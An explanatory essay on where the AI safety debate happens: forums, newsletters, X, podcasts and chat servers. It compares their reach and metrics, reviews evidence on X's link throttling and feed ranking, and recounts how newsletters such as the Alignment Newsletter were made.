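# Newsletters, Social Media, Podcasts and Chat Servers in the AI Safety Debate

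## What are the channels, and how do they differ?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. The people who argue about it include staff at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), academics, independent researchers, campaigners, journalists, and critics who think the field exaggerates its largest risks or neglects more immediate ones. Much of the argument happens outside research papers. In *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, Robertson and Elverlin (2025) announced a new page on the directory AISafety.com for people who want to keep up with the subject. The page sorts its recommendations into articles, blogs, books, forums, newsletters, podcasts, X accounts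 and YouTube channels.

The four main channels are newsletters, X (Twitter until July 2023), podcasts, and chat servers on Discord or Slack. Much of the debate took place on the forums before it spread to these channels, so the forums are the natural point of comparison.

A forum here means a public discussion site with long posts, voting and threaded comments. The main ones are LessWrong, a general site about reasoning and AI; the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research whose posts also appear on LessWrong; and the Effective Altruism Forum, used by a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the scores affect what other readers see first. Robertson and Elverlin's announcement on LessWrong, for example, had a score of 33 and two comments, with the higher-scoring comment on top. In it, a reader suggested four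 Substack newsletters and three podcasts for the new page, and Robertson replied below it that some of them had been added. Later readers can find the post, the suggestion and the reply at one address, with a link to the site's moderation log.

### How each channel carries a message

A newsletter is a series of articles that a writer emails to people who signed up for it, and usually also publishes on the web. Many newsletters on AI safety run on Substack, a company that hosts the mailing list, the web pages and any payments. Substack distinguishes followers, who see a writer's short notes in its app, from subscribers, whom the writer can email directly and whose addresses the writer keeps. Writers also gain subscribers through the app. Substack reported in *Product news for writers*, from October 2023, that more than 25% of subscriptions originate there. One reader's likes in the app can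 bring a writer to the attention of that reader's followers.

On X, a post spreads partly by hand and partly by software. A user can repost it, which passes it on to that user's own followers. Feed ranking, the software that selects and orders posts for each user, can also show it to people with no connection to the author. X offers two versions of the feed: "Following" contains posts from accounts the user follows, while "For you" adds posts from strangers. (Advertisements can appear as well.)

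The outline of the second version is public. X released the code for "For you" on 20 January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), and updated it in May. The documentation that X (2026) supplies with the code describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches all other posts for ones that resemble what the user has engaged with before.
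2. Filters remove duplicates, posts past a certain age, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.
3. A model estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Among them are liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post, and reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ (weight × probability of the action). Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
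5. After some adjustments, such as a reduction for several posts by the same author, the highest-scoring posts go into the feed.

The documentation doesn't give the weights, so this example uses invented ones: a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a report −20. If 10% of users would like a careful summary of a paper and 1% would reply to it, the summary scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If 6% would like a provocative claim about the same paper, 5% would reply to it and 0.1% would report it, the claim scores 0.06 + 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.29 and appears higher. With other weights the order could reverse. None of the fifteen actions directly measures accuracy, so accuracy affects the score only if it changes what users do.

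Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, warned in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code X released is less transparent than it seems. Outsiders could find preferences written into earlier versions, including one for Elon Musk's posts, but a trained model now selects the posts.

There is better evidence that the ranked feed has any effect at all. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed it. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a modest effect. The experiment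 predates the ranking software that X published in 2026, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The 76% figure is perhaps more useful here, since it suggests that most people on X see a post because software selected it, and may never see one from an author they follow.

X also ranks the replies under a post. The factors it lists include whether the original author has replied, whether the reader follows the person replying, and whether that person pays for X Premium. On a forum, by contrast, a good objection rises when readers vote for it.

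A podcast is a series of recorded episodes, in this field mostly conversations of an hour or more between a host and a guest. Listeners' apps fetch each episode from a server where the publisher has put it. Apple Podcasts does this automatically for anyone who follows a show, according to Apple. Many shows also release video versions on YouTube or Spotify. A guest has time to explain how an argument works, and the host can ask what would change the guest's mind, but anyone else who objects has to do so in another episode or on another channel.

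A chat server is a group space on Discord or Slack, divided into topic channels where short messages appear in chronological order. Only members can read them, though many Discord servers let anyone with the link join. Exchanges are quick and informal. A question about a failed experiment may get an answer within minutes from someone who ran the same code last week. Chat servers have no equivalent of the "For you" feed, so messages reach outsiders when a member copies them.

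These channels overlap. Authors cross-post (publish the same text on a second platform) and advertise newsletters and podcast episodes on X, often with a thread (a series of linked short posts) summarizing the main points.

### Speed, reach, depth and permanence

The channels differ in speed, reach, depth and permanence. Speed is how soon the first messages follow an event, such as the release of a paper, and how soon replies follow a message. Reach is how many people a message gets to and who they are, since ten thousand policy staff are a very different audience from ten thousand members of the public. Depth is how much of the method, evidence, qualifications and replies to objections a message includes. Permanence is the chance that somebody can still find the message months or years later, unaltered and with its context.

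The table uses plain type for facts about how the software works and *italics* for tendencies in how people use it, which have many exceptions.

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Depth | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | *Days; many appear weekly or monthly* | Goes to everyone on the list. *Outsiders arrive through links and recommendations* | Room for long articles. *Carries context and one writer's judgement* | Subscribers hold an email copy that later edits do not reach. *A web copy usually exists too* |
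| X | Public at once. *Reactions within minutes* | Ranking and reposts can carry a post far beyond the author's followers. *Most posts stay small and a few become huge* | *Main finding and perhaps a chart, with few qualifications* | The author can delete a post, and "For you" filters out old ones. *Attention fades within days* |
| Podcast | *Days or weeks, for booking, recording and editing* | Apps can deliver episodes to followers automatically. *A loyal audience, wider than the field on general-interest shows* | Room for hours of talk. *Strong on reasoning, weak on figures and references* | Lasts as long as the publisher keeps the file online. *Hard to search without a transcript* |
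| Chat server | Appears at once. *Replies within minutes or hours* | Members only | *Technical detail in fragments that assume shared context* | Closed to readers outside the server. *Old exchanges are hard to find* |
| Forum | Public at once for established users. *Days to write a long post* | Open to any reader, with votes affecting prominence. *Mostly people already in the field* | Room for long posts, with objections attached. *Method and caveats in full* | Post and comments share a public address. *Stays readable for years* |

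The depth column has the most italics, and its entries seem right to me only as descriptions of how people usually use each channel. X lets some users publish long posts, and some researchers use threads to explain a method step by step, while a forum post can be three careless paragraphs. A chat server's reach is about as close to a hard limit as anything in the table, but people can still share screenshots outside the server.

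### What a view, a subscriber and a download count

Each channel comes with its own audience figure, and people quote these figures side by side as if they measured the same thing.

A view on X is one display of a post. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees the post anywhere on X adds to the total, including its author, and a person who sees it on a computer and then on a phone adds two views. X's developer documentation calls a view an impression and defines it by the post's appearance on a screen, so a user who scrolls past without reading counts the same as one who reads it. The total excludes displays of the post embedded in news articles and screenshots on other sites, so it can also understate how often the post was seen.

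A newsletter's subscriber count is the number of addresses on its mailing list at a given date. It doesn't measure how many people read a particular issue. Substack gives writers other figures for that, and Pubstack Success' *How to Understand Substack Stats (And What Actually Matters)* works through them for one post. Substack sent the post to 8,630 recipients, and its open rate was 29.59%, or roughly 2,550 people. It had 5,088 views, because views include repeat visits and readers who came from the web. Each of these three figures is a defensible measure of the post's audience, but the largest is more than three times the smallest.

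Newsletter open rates are unreliable. An email service typically records an open when a tiny image in the message loads, and Apple's Mail Privacy Protection can load that image even if the reader never opens the message. In a statement quoted by the Apple news site 9to5Mac, Substack said that opens reported from Apple Mail are generally less reliable than those from other email programs.

A podcast download is a file transfer. Publishers count downloads from their server records because most podcast players send them no information about playback, as IAB UK's *Standardising Measurement* explains. Under the advertising industry's guidelines, a download counts once the app has fetched enough of the file for one minute of listening. The counting software first discards bot traffic and other false requests, then merges repeat requests within a 24-hour window. It identifies a listener by the combination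 of internet address and app. This method can overcount listeners, since a person who fetches the same episode on Monday and Thursday counts twice. It can also undercount them, since two colleagues who use the same app on the same office network may count once.

IAB Tech Lab, which maintains the guidelines, explains in its *Podcast Measurement Guidance & Compliance* that its working group chose "downloads" over "listens" because measurement companies usually cannot tell whether anyone listened. It adds that the companies it certifies will still report somewhat different numbers, but that the fivefold or tenfold gaps that were one reason for the standard should disappear.

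Some apps also report plays, which are a separate measure from downloads. Spotify's *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience* sets the threshold for a play at thirty seconds of watching or listening. Apple counts any playback longer than zero seconds. The trade publication Podnews found that its weekly show had 2,093 downloads to Apple Podcasts in one month but 3,200 plays there, apparently because every press of the play button counted. Whether the threshold is thirty or sixty seconds seems to matter much less than whether plays or downloads are counted. When the hosting company RSS.com recalculated its download figures at thirty seconds for Podnews, they rose by about 1%.

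Adding up subscribers, views and downloads does not give the size of an audience, because one person can be counted several times without reading or hearing anything. Suppose a researcher subscribes to a newsletter but has not opened it since spring. She scrolls past a thread's first post on her laptop and again on her phone, which also automatically downloads a podcast episode that she later deletes unheard. She is counted as one subscriber, two views and one download, which add up to an apparent audience of four.

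A million views can't be compared directly with ten thousand subscribers, because the two figures count different things over different periods. Converting one into the other would require knowing how often the same people saw the post, how many read it, and how many subscribers open a typical issue, and those rates vary from one post or newsletter to the next. Comparing figures from one source over time is safer, provided that the counting rules stay the same. Pubstack Success recommends this for open rates in particular, because they tend to fall as a list grows, from perhaps 80% on a tiny list to 30% on a larger one.

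Likes and comments don't show how many people a newsletter reaches. The same guide describes an article sent to 14,000 subscribers that drew 73 likes, 16 comments and 64 poll responses, even though it was written for the kind of people who answer polls.

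## How did the debate move from forums to X, and where did it go next?

Before the forums, small groups argued about superhuman AI on email lists such as Extropians and SL4 in the 1990s and early 2000s. In 2006, Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum followed in 2014 and the AI Alignment Forum in 2018.

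By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level, and X had little to do with the decline. Around 2013, Yudkowsky had turned to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of the site's most popular authors, had started putting most of his work on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and later became Lightcone Infrastructure, which still runs it. Lightcone reports that almost every measure of activity rose four- or fivefold between 2017 and 2024, to about twice the old peak.

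Twitter grew alongside the forums. *Longtermism ⋂ Twitter*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that Twitter would host "a significant chunk" of the discussion among longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. Writers would publish long pieces on the Forum, Medium or personal blogs, then share them on Twitter. The post's author thought this was mostly fine, but that it was worth making some effort to limit polarization.

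Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month later. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, from September 2026, partly attributes X's role in the AI community to this timing, because researchers and technology executives already knew one another on the platform when the race to build better models began. The new interest also reached the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI safety was the most frequent topic from March 2023 onward, even though the total number of posts and comments fell that year.

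The influx also brought organized opponents. Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 and became widely known in 2023. Its supporters want AI development to go as fast as possible. They argue that technology and growth have done more for human welfare than caution has. They also borrow from physics to argue that life and intelligence tend to spread by capturing more energy, so resisting the process is futile or wrong. Many of them regard regulation as a greater danger than AI itself, because it could give governments and a few large companies control of the technology. The name plays on effective altruism, and supporters added "e/acc" to their display names, so readers could tell which side a poster was on. Few accelerationists wrote on LessWrong, so safety advocates who wanted to argue with them mostly had to do it on Twitter.

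### Substack and the trouble with links

Many authors settled on the arrangement that *Longtermism ⋂ Twitter* had predicted, using Substack for their longer writing. This arrangement depends on links, which Twitter (now X) has treated erratically since 2022. In December 2022 it banned links to competing social networks, then quickly reversed the decision.

The dispute with Substack came four months later. On Wednesday 5 April 2023, Substack announced Notes, a feed of short posts much like Twitter's. Mollman (2023) reported in *Substack was hamstrung by Twitter right after it announced a rival service* that by that Friday Twitter was blocking likes, retweets and comments on any tweet that linked to a Substack newsletter. Substack's writers also could no longer embed tweets in their articles. Musk accused Substack of trying to download a large part of Twitter's database to start its rival service,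 which Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, denied. The restrictions were gone by late Saturday, according to Engadget's *Twitter stops throttling tweets with Substack links* (2023), although a search for "substack" still returned results for "newsletter".

The block lasted only days, but that summer Substack links were delayed, which was less visible. In August 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, people who clicked on links to several sites that Musk had criticized, including Substack, Facebook and *The New York Times*, waited about five seconds. X can hold up this traffic because it sends every outside link through its own address, t.co, first. X seemed to drop the delays after *The Washington Post* exposed them.

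X had dropped only some of its delays on links to competitors. For The Markup's *Twitter is still throttling competitors' links* (2023), reporters picked 20 sites that X seemed likely to target and a random control group. They requested links to all of them every hour for four days from New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. Links to Substack, Bluesky, Facebook and Instagram took an average of 2,544 milliseconds to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for the control group. The same links showed no such delay through Bitly, an ordinary link-shortening service. This is among the clearest evidence on X's behavior, because the test measured the delay directly and the control group rules out a general slowdown.

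It is harder to establish whether X also reduces the reach of posts with links. The largest measurement comes from *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024), which used two collections of posts with view counts, one about military aid to Ukraine (November 2022 to March 2023) and one about the 2024 US election. Neither collection is about AI. The researchers compared the visibility of posts with and without outside links, adjusting for the author's popularity. The median for posts with links was about eight times lower in the Ukraine collection and about four times lower in the election one. The researchers attribute the gap to the algorithm in their abstract, but acknowledge in the paper that their data cannot establish this.

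Nikita Bier, X's head of product, offered a different explanation in October 2025. He denied that X lowers the rank of posts with links and said that readers who open a link forget to like or reply to the original post, so the system gets no clear signal of its quality. Jay Baxter, an engineer at X, added that like rates on such posts are naturally lower, according to *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025). Engadget's *X is testing a new way of opening links in posts* described a test in which the like and repost buttons stay in view when a reader opens a link. In April 2026 Bier answered a complaint about link penalties with "Fake news", according to *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026), and advised people to put links in the body of the post.

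Bier's mechanism would produce a gap even without a rule against links. The careful summary in the earlier scoring example earned 0.10 from likes and 0.05 from replies. If it had included a link, and half the people who would have liked or replied to it had left to read the article instead, its score would have fallen from 0.15 to 0.075 and it would have reached fewer people.

Musk's statements complicate the denials. PPC Land's *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026) reports that he acknowledged in 2024 that posts with links got less reach. In July 2026, when the investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalizing links, Musk answered, "We haven't for over a year." Both statements can be true if X ended a penalty before the summer of 2025. Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, replied that indirect pressures on links might still exist. PPC Land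 had reached a similar view after examining the code X published in January 2026, which contained no rule against links but did not count clicks on them as engagement. PPC Land also claims that posts with links got 94% fewer views, a gap of roughly seventeen times. That would be at least double any gap Galeazzi and colleagues found, and the claim needs independent confirmation.

The data from Galeazzi and colleagues end with the 2024 election, so they don't show whether Musk's claim about the period since is true. For years, though, many writers left the link out of the main post and put it in the first reply, where only readers who opened the thread would find it. This gave them a reason to put more of the argument on X. Nobody seems to have measured how much of it they moved there.

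### Why authors say they post on X

A LessWrong reader who refuses to use X asked why some of the community's writers publish only there, rather than also posting the same text elsewhere. The thread's title begins *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people*. ("Rationality" is the community's name for its main interest, the study of how to reason well.) Yudkowsky was the obvious example, since he was far more active on X than on LessWrong, which he founded. The reader had been following such writers through a mirror site that shows posts without an account, but this stopped working for one writer when she limited her posts to approved followers.

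Several replies were about norms. One commenter wrote that LessWrong users expect a high ratio of substance to noise, and that much of what people post on X is joking. A frequent X poster who mostly replies to others said it would make sense to bring almost none of those posts to LessWrong, because the cultures differ so much. Another agreed and said posts from X would need to be completely rewritten first. The original questioner objected that some of Yudkowsky's posts take real effort, and that a few had already become full LessWrong articles, including one on universal basic income and poverty.

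LessWrong has a section called Quick Takes for shorter, rougher posts. One commenter thought people already used it to avoid the harsher judgement that full posts attract, and feared that an even looser section would draw everyone away from writing full posts. The programmer and essayist Luu makes a similar point about platforms in general in *Why do people post on [bad platform] instead of [good platform]?*. Luu argues that many people find it easier to write several short pieces than one long one, and that the barrier is emotional and has little to do with the number of clicks.

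The commenter who mostly replies to others gave the reason most relevant to the safety debate. This person's replies were meant less for the person being answered than for "convincing the audience" or "correcting the record". The commenter found this a bit sad but thought it improved public discussion overall. A correction posted on LessWrong would not reach the people who had seen the false claim on X, so anyone with this aim has to reply on X.

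In less high-minded replies, one commenter compared using X to playing in the mud, and another pointed out that followers bring money and help promote an author's other work, which rewards provocation. A long argument followed over whether one popular writer's expressions of bafflement were sincere or bait. (Whether X also damages its users' thinking is a separate dispute.) Habit matters too, since moving or even cross-posting means setting up accounts and changing routines.

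In 2024, *Where is the Town Square?*, another question on LessWrong, was already asking whether X still mattered for influencing policymakers in the US, EU, UK and China, along with voters and experts, now that many people had left it.

These reasons are self-reported, and they come from a skewed group. The respondents were still reading LessWrong, and most of the writers under discussion did not take part. Writers may also prefer to cite public service rather than the pleasure of having a large following. Separating the causes would require tracking where the same writers posted over time and checking whether they moved after a change in audience, pay or forum rules. Without such a study, "correcting the record" is a plausible motive for some writers, but its effect on the overall move is unmeasured.

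### Who argues about AI on X

Brooks and Dupuis, who were exploring what language models can do to make sense of public arguments, published an attempt to map the debate in November 2025. It began with about 50 accounts that Brooks picked by hand because he thought they focused on high-quality discussion of AI. From there the work went roughly as follows:

1. A program collected the accounts that these accounts followed, then the accounts that those followed, and so on.
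2. It ranked everyone by a version of PageRank, a method in which an account gains authority when accounts that already have authority follow it.
3. A language model read up to 1,000 recent posts from each account and scored how relevant they were to AI. This was to keep out people who were merely famous.
4. Brooks removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.
5. For the top 740 or so accounts, he gathered posts made after 1 March 2023, up to 1,000 per account and about 400,000 altogether. A language model summarized each person's views, and he grouped the summaries.

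He identified five clusters. The first, which he called the pragmatic safety establishment, regards catastrophic risk as real but manageable with good institutions and technical safeguards. The second, the "high P(doom)ers", believes that superhuman AI will kill everyone by default and wants an international halt. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. The third wants to scale models up as quickly as possible and treats safety as an engineering problem to solve along the way. The fourth sees the concentration of AI in a few closed companies as the main danger and wants models released openly. The fifth doubts that current methods lead to general intelligence and would rather talk about present harms such as bias and labor exploitation.

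This is a useful rough guide to the positions, and it shows that people on X argue over much more than whether to speed up or slow down. It can't show how many people hold each view. Authority starts with the 50 chosen accounts and spreads through whom people follow, so a large community that those accounts don't follow would rank low or never appear. If someone else had chosen the 50, there might have been a sixth cluster, or one of the five might be missing. The cap on followers removes the accounts with the widest audiences. The posts start three months after ChatGPT's release, too late to show how the influx changed the debate.

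Labelling by a language model adds errors that are harder to see. The clusters group a model's summaries of posts, and people on X are often joking. Someone who mocks predictions of doom every day uses the same vocabulary as someone who believes them, so the model may confuse the two. A careful version of the study would have people label a few hundred accounts without seeing the model's labels, then report how often they matched.

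### Bluesky, Truth Social and Threads

Some researchers left X, or at least opened a second account. In *Why you should join Bluesky*, published that August, Antoniak (2024) argued to computer scientists that Bluesky worked almost exactly like Twitter, no longer required an invitation, let users build their own feeds and already had an active research community. Safety researchers would not necessarily find the same debate there.

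The second half of the Brooks and Dupuis study compared Bluesky with Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, as stand-ins for the American left and right. Both had about 2 million daily users, many of whom had left Twitter for political reasons. Brooks and Dupuis used keywords to collect about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, then discarded those that did not discuss AI as a technology. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, extract claims from 10,000 posts per platform, which produced about 34,000 claims in total, each labeled by its attitude to AI. Among the topics that drew engagement on both sites, the model found 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, some of them duplicates. Brooks and Dupuis acknowledged that it sometimes missed sarcasm and reported the opposite of what the writer meant.

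The headline result was that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. A commenter thought the chart above this sentence showed instead that 64% of Bluesky's claims were *somewhat* negative and 15% were very negative. On that reading, Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims, though 79% of Bluesky's claims were still negative to some degree. A co-author replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and that the Truth Social data were poor, but was much more confident that almost nothing on Bluesky was positive about AI.

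Neither figure is safe to quote until someone corrects the text or the chart. The finding that few Bluesky posts are enthusiastic about AI has better support, since a manual search of the data also found hardly any that clearly favored it. If that finding holds, a safety researcher who moves to Bluesky will find many people who dislike AI and few of the company staff and accelerationists who do much of the arguing on X.

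Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, has a larger general audience than X. Axios cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026 and X had 125 million. Yet the same article describes X as the AI industry's group chat, where model releases, papers, hiring moves and resignations appear first. Its examples include Andrej Karpathy coining "vibe coding" there in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang opening an account in July 2026, Chinese researchers using X to reach readers abroad, and a resignation thread by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic that passed 100 million views in September 2026.

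These two findings are compatible. Similarweb estimates how many people in the general public open an app on their phones, while Axios describes where a few thousand insiders, at most, discuss their work. Ordinary users can spread across several networks while insiders stay on X, since each insider is there mainly because the others are. Still, the claim about insiders rests on examples, and a reporter who looks for AI news on X will find examples there even if many insiders post elsewhere. Brooks's map covers only X, so it can't confirm the claim either. A fair test would take a list of researchers from a source outside social media, such as the bylines of recent safety papers, and count how many post on each network.

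### Did the debate leave the forums?

LessWrong grew in 2025, which suggests that authors had not simply moved away from the forums. In a fundraising post that December, Lightcone called 2025 the site's biggest year yet, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65% more sessions and page views. Lightcone reported totals of 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for the year.

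The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The same post reproduces Lightcone's estimates from a year earlier, which were around 3 million users and 20 million views a year. Compared with those estimates, users rose by 40% and views by only 10%. The older figures were round numbers used in a rough calculation of advertising income, so they may have been too high, but a reader deciding whether to donate would want to know which comparison is right.

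More visitors also doesn't necessarily mean more debate. Lightcone says that the amount of new content submitted to LessWrong more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text. Chatbots now send hundreds to thousands of people a day to the site. Some of them will become serious contributors, but others submit essays written by a model, which moderators then have to read. The number of accepted posts and comments by established users would be a better measure of debate.

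The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that usage fell steadily throughout 2024 and then held fairly stable in the first months of 2025. A commenter on the update by CEA (2025) put engagement at around 240 hours a day, equivalent to 480 people each reading for half an hour. Monthly users dropped by 35% between November 2022 and November 2024. X is a weak explanation for this decline, because applications to the movement's main conferences also dropped, by 42% between 2022 and 2024, and people who merely preferred arguing on X would have had no reason to stop applying. The collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, probably explains more.

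So the evidence suggests that the debate spread to new channels rather than leaving the forums, at least up to the end of 2025, where these figures stop. Some well-known writers now argue mostly on X, but others have their blog posts automatically cross-posted to LessWrong. Newer work may first appear elsewhere. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, has its own website, which Lightcone helped to build. The site drew about 5 million users that year, more than LessWrong did, and about 10 million page views. The two most popular YouTube videos about the scenario had roughly 9 million and 4 million views.

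The forums probably host a smaller share of the debate than they once did. Lightcone reprints comments from one donor who credits LessWrong with years of fast feedback that academic philosophy could not provide. The donor expects LessWrong to matter less in the future because people can now discuss advanced AI in so many other places.

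## What do newsletters contribute?

More papers, model reports and bills about AI appear each week than anyone has time to read. Newsletter writers read some of them for their subscribers, and newsletters differ mostly in what their writers do with the material. The Alignment Newsletter and Import AI summarize research papers and comment on them. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly posts comment on what people said and did about AI that week. Transformer is a news publication with its own reporters. The AI Safety Newsletter belongs to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and public education on the risks the newsletter covers.

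### How a digest is made

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Someone at a CHAI seminar had suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah was already collecting papers for himself, so he offered to do it alone. He tested the newsletter inside CHAI for nearly two months before opening it to the public in April 2018. His *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) describes the work in unusual detail.

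He found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting new preprints. Twitter became less useful because it kept showing him attention-grabbing posts even though he tried not to click on them, and Arxiv Sanity more or less stopped working for him. He still had too much to read, and by the fourth trial issue he had more links than he could summarize, so he sent some without summaries.

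Shah's 2021 *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* distinguishes two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" gives the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An "explanation" also covers the main ideas behind the results, explains jargon and adds examples, so that most readers can skip the paper. Shah wrote more explanations over time, and often aimed to make his summary of a paper more useful than its abstract, introduction and conclusion together.

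Then he added an opinion, which he thought was probably the newsletter's most important feature. Researchers write up ideas they already believe are important, so even when they are honest, their papers tend to be too positive about the work. A researcher who didn't do the work can tell readers how much it matters.

Shah's public opinions were rarely harsh, because he kept strong criticism for a private edition that only CHAI members received. He estimated that if he disliked a paper and then talked to its authors, there was about a 90% chance he would come to think better of it. He also didn't want to alienate people, or to attack a weak version of a view in front of much of the field. He acknowledged that leaving out part of what he believed made it easier to give a false impression by accident.

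Correcting errors was the weakest step. Shah cross-posted each issue of the newsletter to LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Twitter, but apart from one colleague he often talked to, he got a comment on its content only about once every three or four weeks. He knew of few mistakes and thought this was mainly because nobody was telling him about them. One reader said people rarely commented because most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment, and because its mild opinions gave nobody an urgent reason to object. The reader suggested posting individual summaries on the AI Alignment Forum, ideally before the email went out, so people could fix errors in time. Shah expected few comments but thought it was worth trying.

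He also kept every summary in a public spreadsheet and told readers to think of the emails as a log of changes to it. Researchers who came across an unfamiliar paper could look up its summary there before reading it, so old issues stayed useful.

### Why the Alignment Newsletter stopped

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. Over the first year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, including 300 to 400 that he would not otherwise have spent reading and summarizing papers. That is eight to ten extra working weeks. He compared it to the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including writing the papers.

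The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and 2,443 two years later. The open rate fell from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number of people opening a typical issue rose from about 450 to about 950. Both rates predate Apple's Mail Privacy Protection, so they are more reliable than most recent open rates. Growth depended partly on other channels. In one week of July 2018, the list grew from 412 to 524, which Shah credited to a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favorite newsletters.

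Shah didn't know who most of the 889 subscribers were. He thought that technical and policy researchers in AI safety could account for only 100 to 200 of them. When he looked up 25 random subscribers, six were researchers with no public interest in catastrophic risk, and he could not easily find another five. Several readers who commented were laypeople or students who skimmed the newsletter to follow the field. One college student admitted that some of the appeal might be feeling part of an elite group, but was also learning the subject by looking up whatever was unclear.

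Shah was also unsure whether all this work justified the hours. He thought the benefit to his and CHAI's reputation would not have been enough by itself. He mainly hoped that researchers would learn about work outside their own specialty, but he admitted that this might not be happening at all. He carried on because readers thanked him often enough.

Sharing the work helped for a while. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped from weekly to fortnightly, and Shah advertised for contributors. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that by September the newsletter had eight active summarizers, who could choose to be paid, and that someone else had taken over publishing. Weekly issues resumed. But by 2021 more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing, and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah decided not to keep recruiting. His views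 had settled, he was covering fewer papers at greater length, and a newsletter built around his opinions was hard to delegate.

In 2022 Shah returned from a long break and told subscribers that he had been busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. By then he was working at DeepMind, and he no longer promised a weekly issue. The last episode listed for the audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is issue 173, from 21 July 2022. The newsletter had plenty of readers when it stopped, but it depended on one researcher doing a lot of skilled work every week, and he had other uses for his time.

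Import AI, which began before Shah's newsletter, is still running. Its author is Jack Clark, a former journalist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Shah regretted not having studied it before he started, because it might have shown him the value of opinions and longer summaries sooner. Clark often puts his own view beside the summary. For example, in an item about a paper on how governments could halt AI progress, he writes that people disagree about the goal but that it helps to look dispassionately at what it would require. He then lists the paper's requirements by category, so even readers who think a halt is a terrible idea learn what one would involve. The requirements for chip location include tracking shipments from manufacturers, gathering computing power into a few registered data centers, and inspecting those centers. Those for chip manufacturing include watching for new factories and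 restricting the equipment and materials.

### What a newsroom adds

Digests start with what others have already published, while a reporter can also ask a legislator's staff how they expect a vote to go, or ask a company for a document it hasn't released. Shakeel Hashim, formerly of *The Economist*, launched Transformer as a weekly newsletter that he mostly wrote himself. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, Filan (2025) interviewed him about why the news media cover AI research so poorly, and one of the main topics was how few resources AI journalism has. A year after the launch, Transformer's *Welcome to Transformer 2.0* announced a managing editor, a reporter and an opinion editor. It reported "thousands" of sign-ups and promised subscribers two or occasionally three emails a week.

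Weekly briefings have a fairly fixed format. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, from October 2025, opens with three one-line items under "Need to know", including a new interim director for the UK's AI Security Institute. A longer article, "The big story", then argues that the 2026 election campaign had already started for AI policy, because two state legislators, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, had just announced that they were running for Congress. The article combines news of the announcements with the writer's interpretation of them, and its description of the two men as "AI safety champions" also suggests where the writer's sympathies lie.

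Longer pieces also mix reporting and judgement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* presents the writer Anton Leicht's argument that safety advocates should accept a particular federal bill, because they would lose time waiting for a better one. The article adds that the advocates won't decide whether the bill passes, since House Democrats have signaled strong opposition and Republican leaders are reportedly skeptical. A reader could reject the article's view of the bill and still use its information about the votes.

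Shah handled criticism by leaving his harshest views out of the public edition. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) instead requires reporters to put criticism to its target before publication and fairly reflect any relevant reply. It does not let sources review drafts. This approach takes longer, but readers see the criticism.

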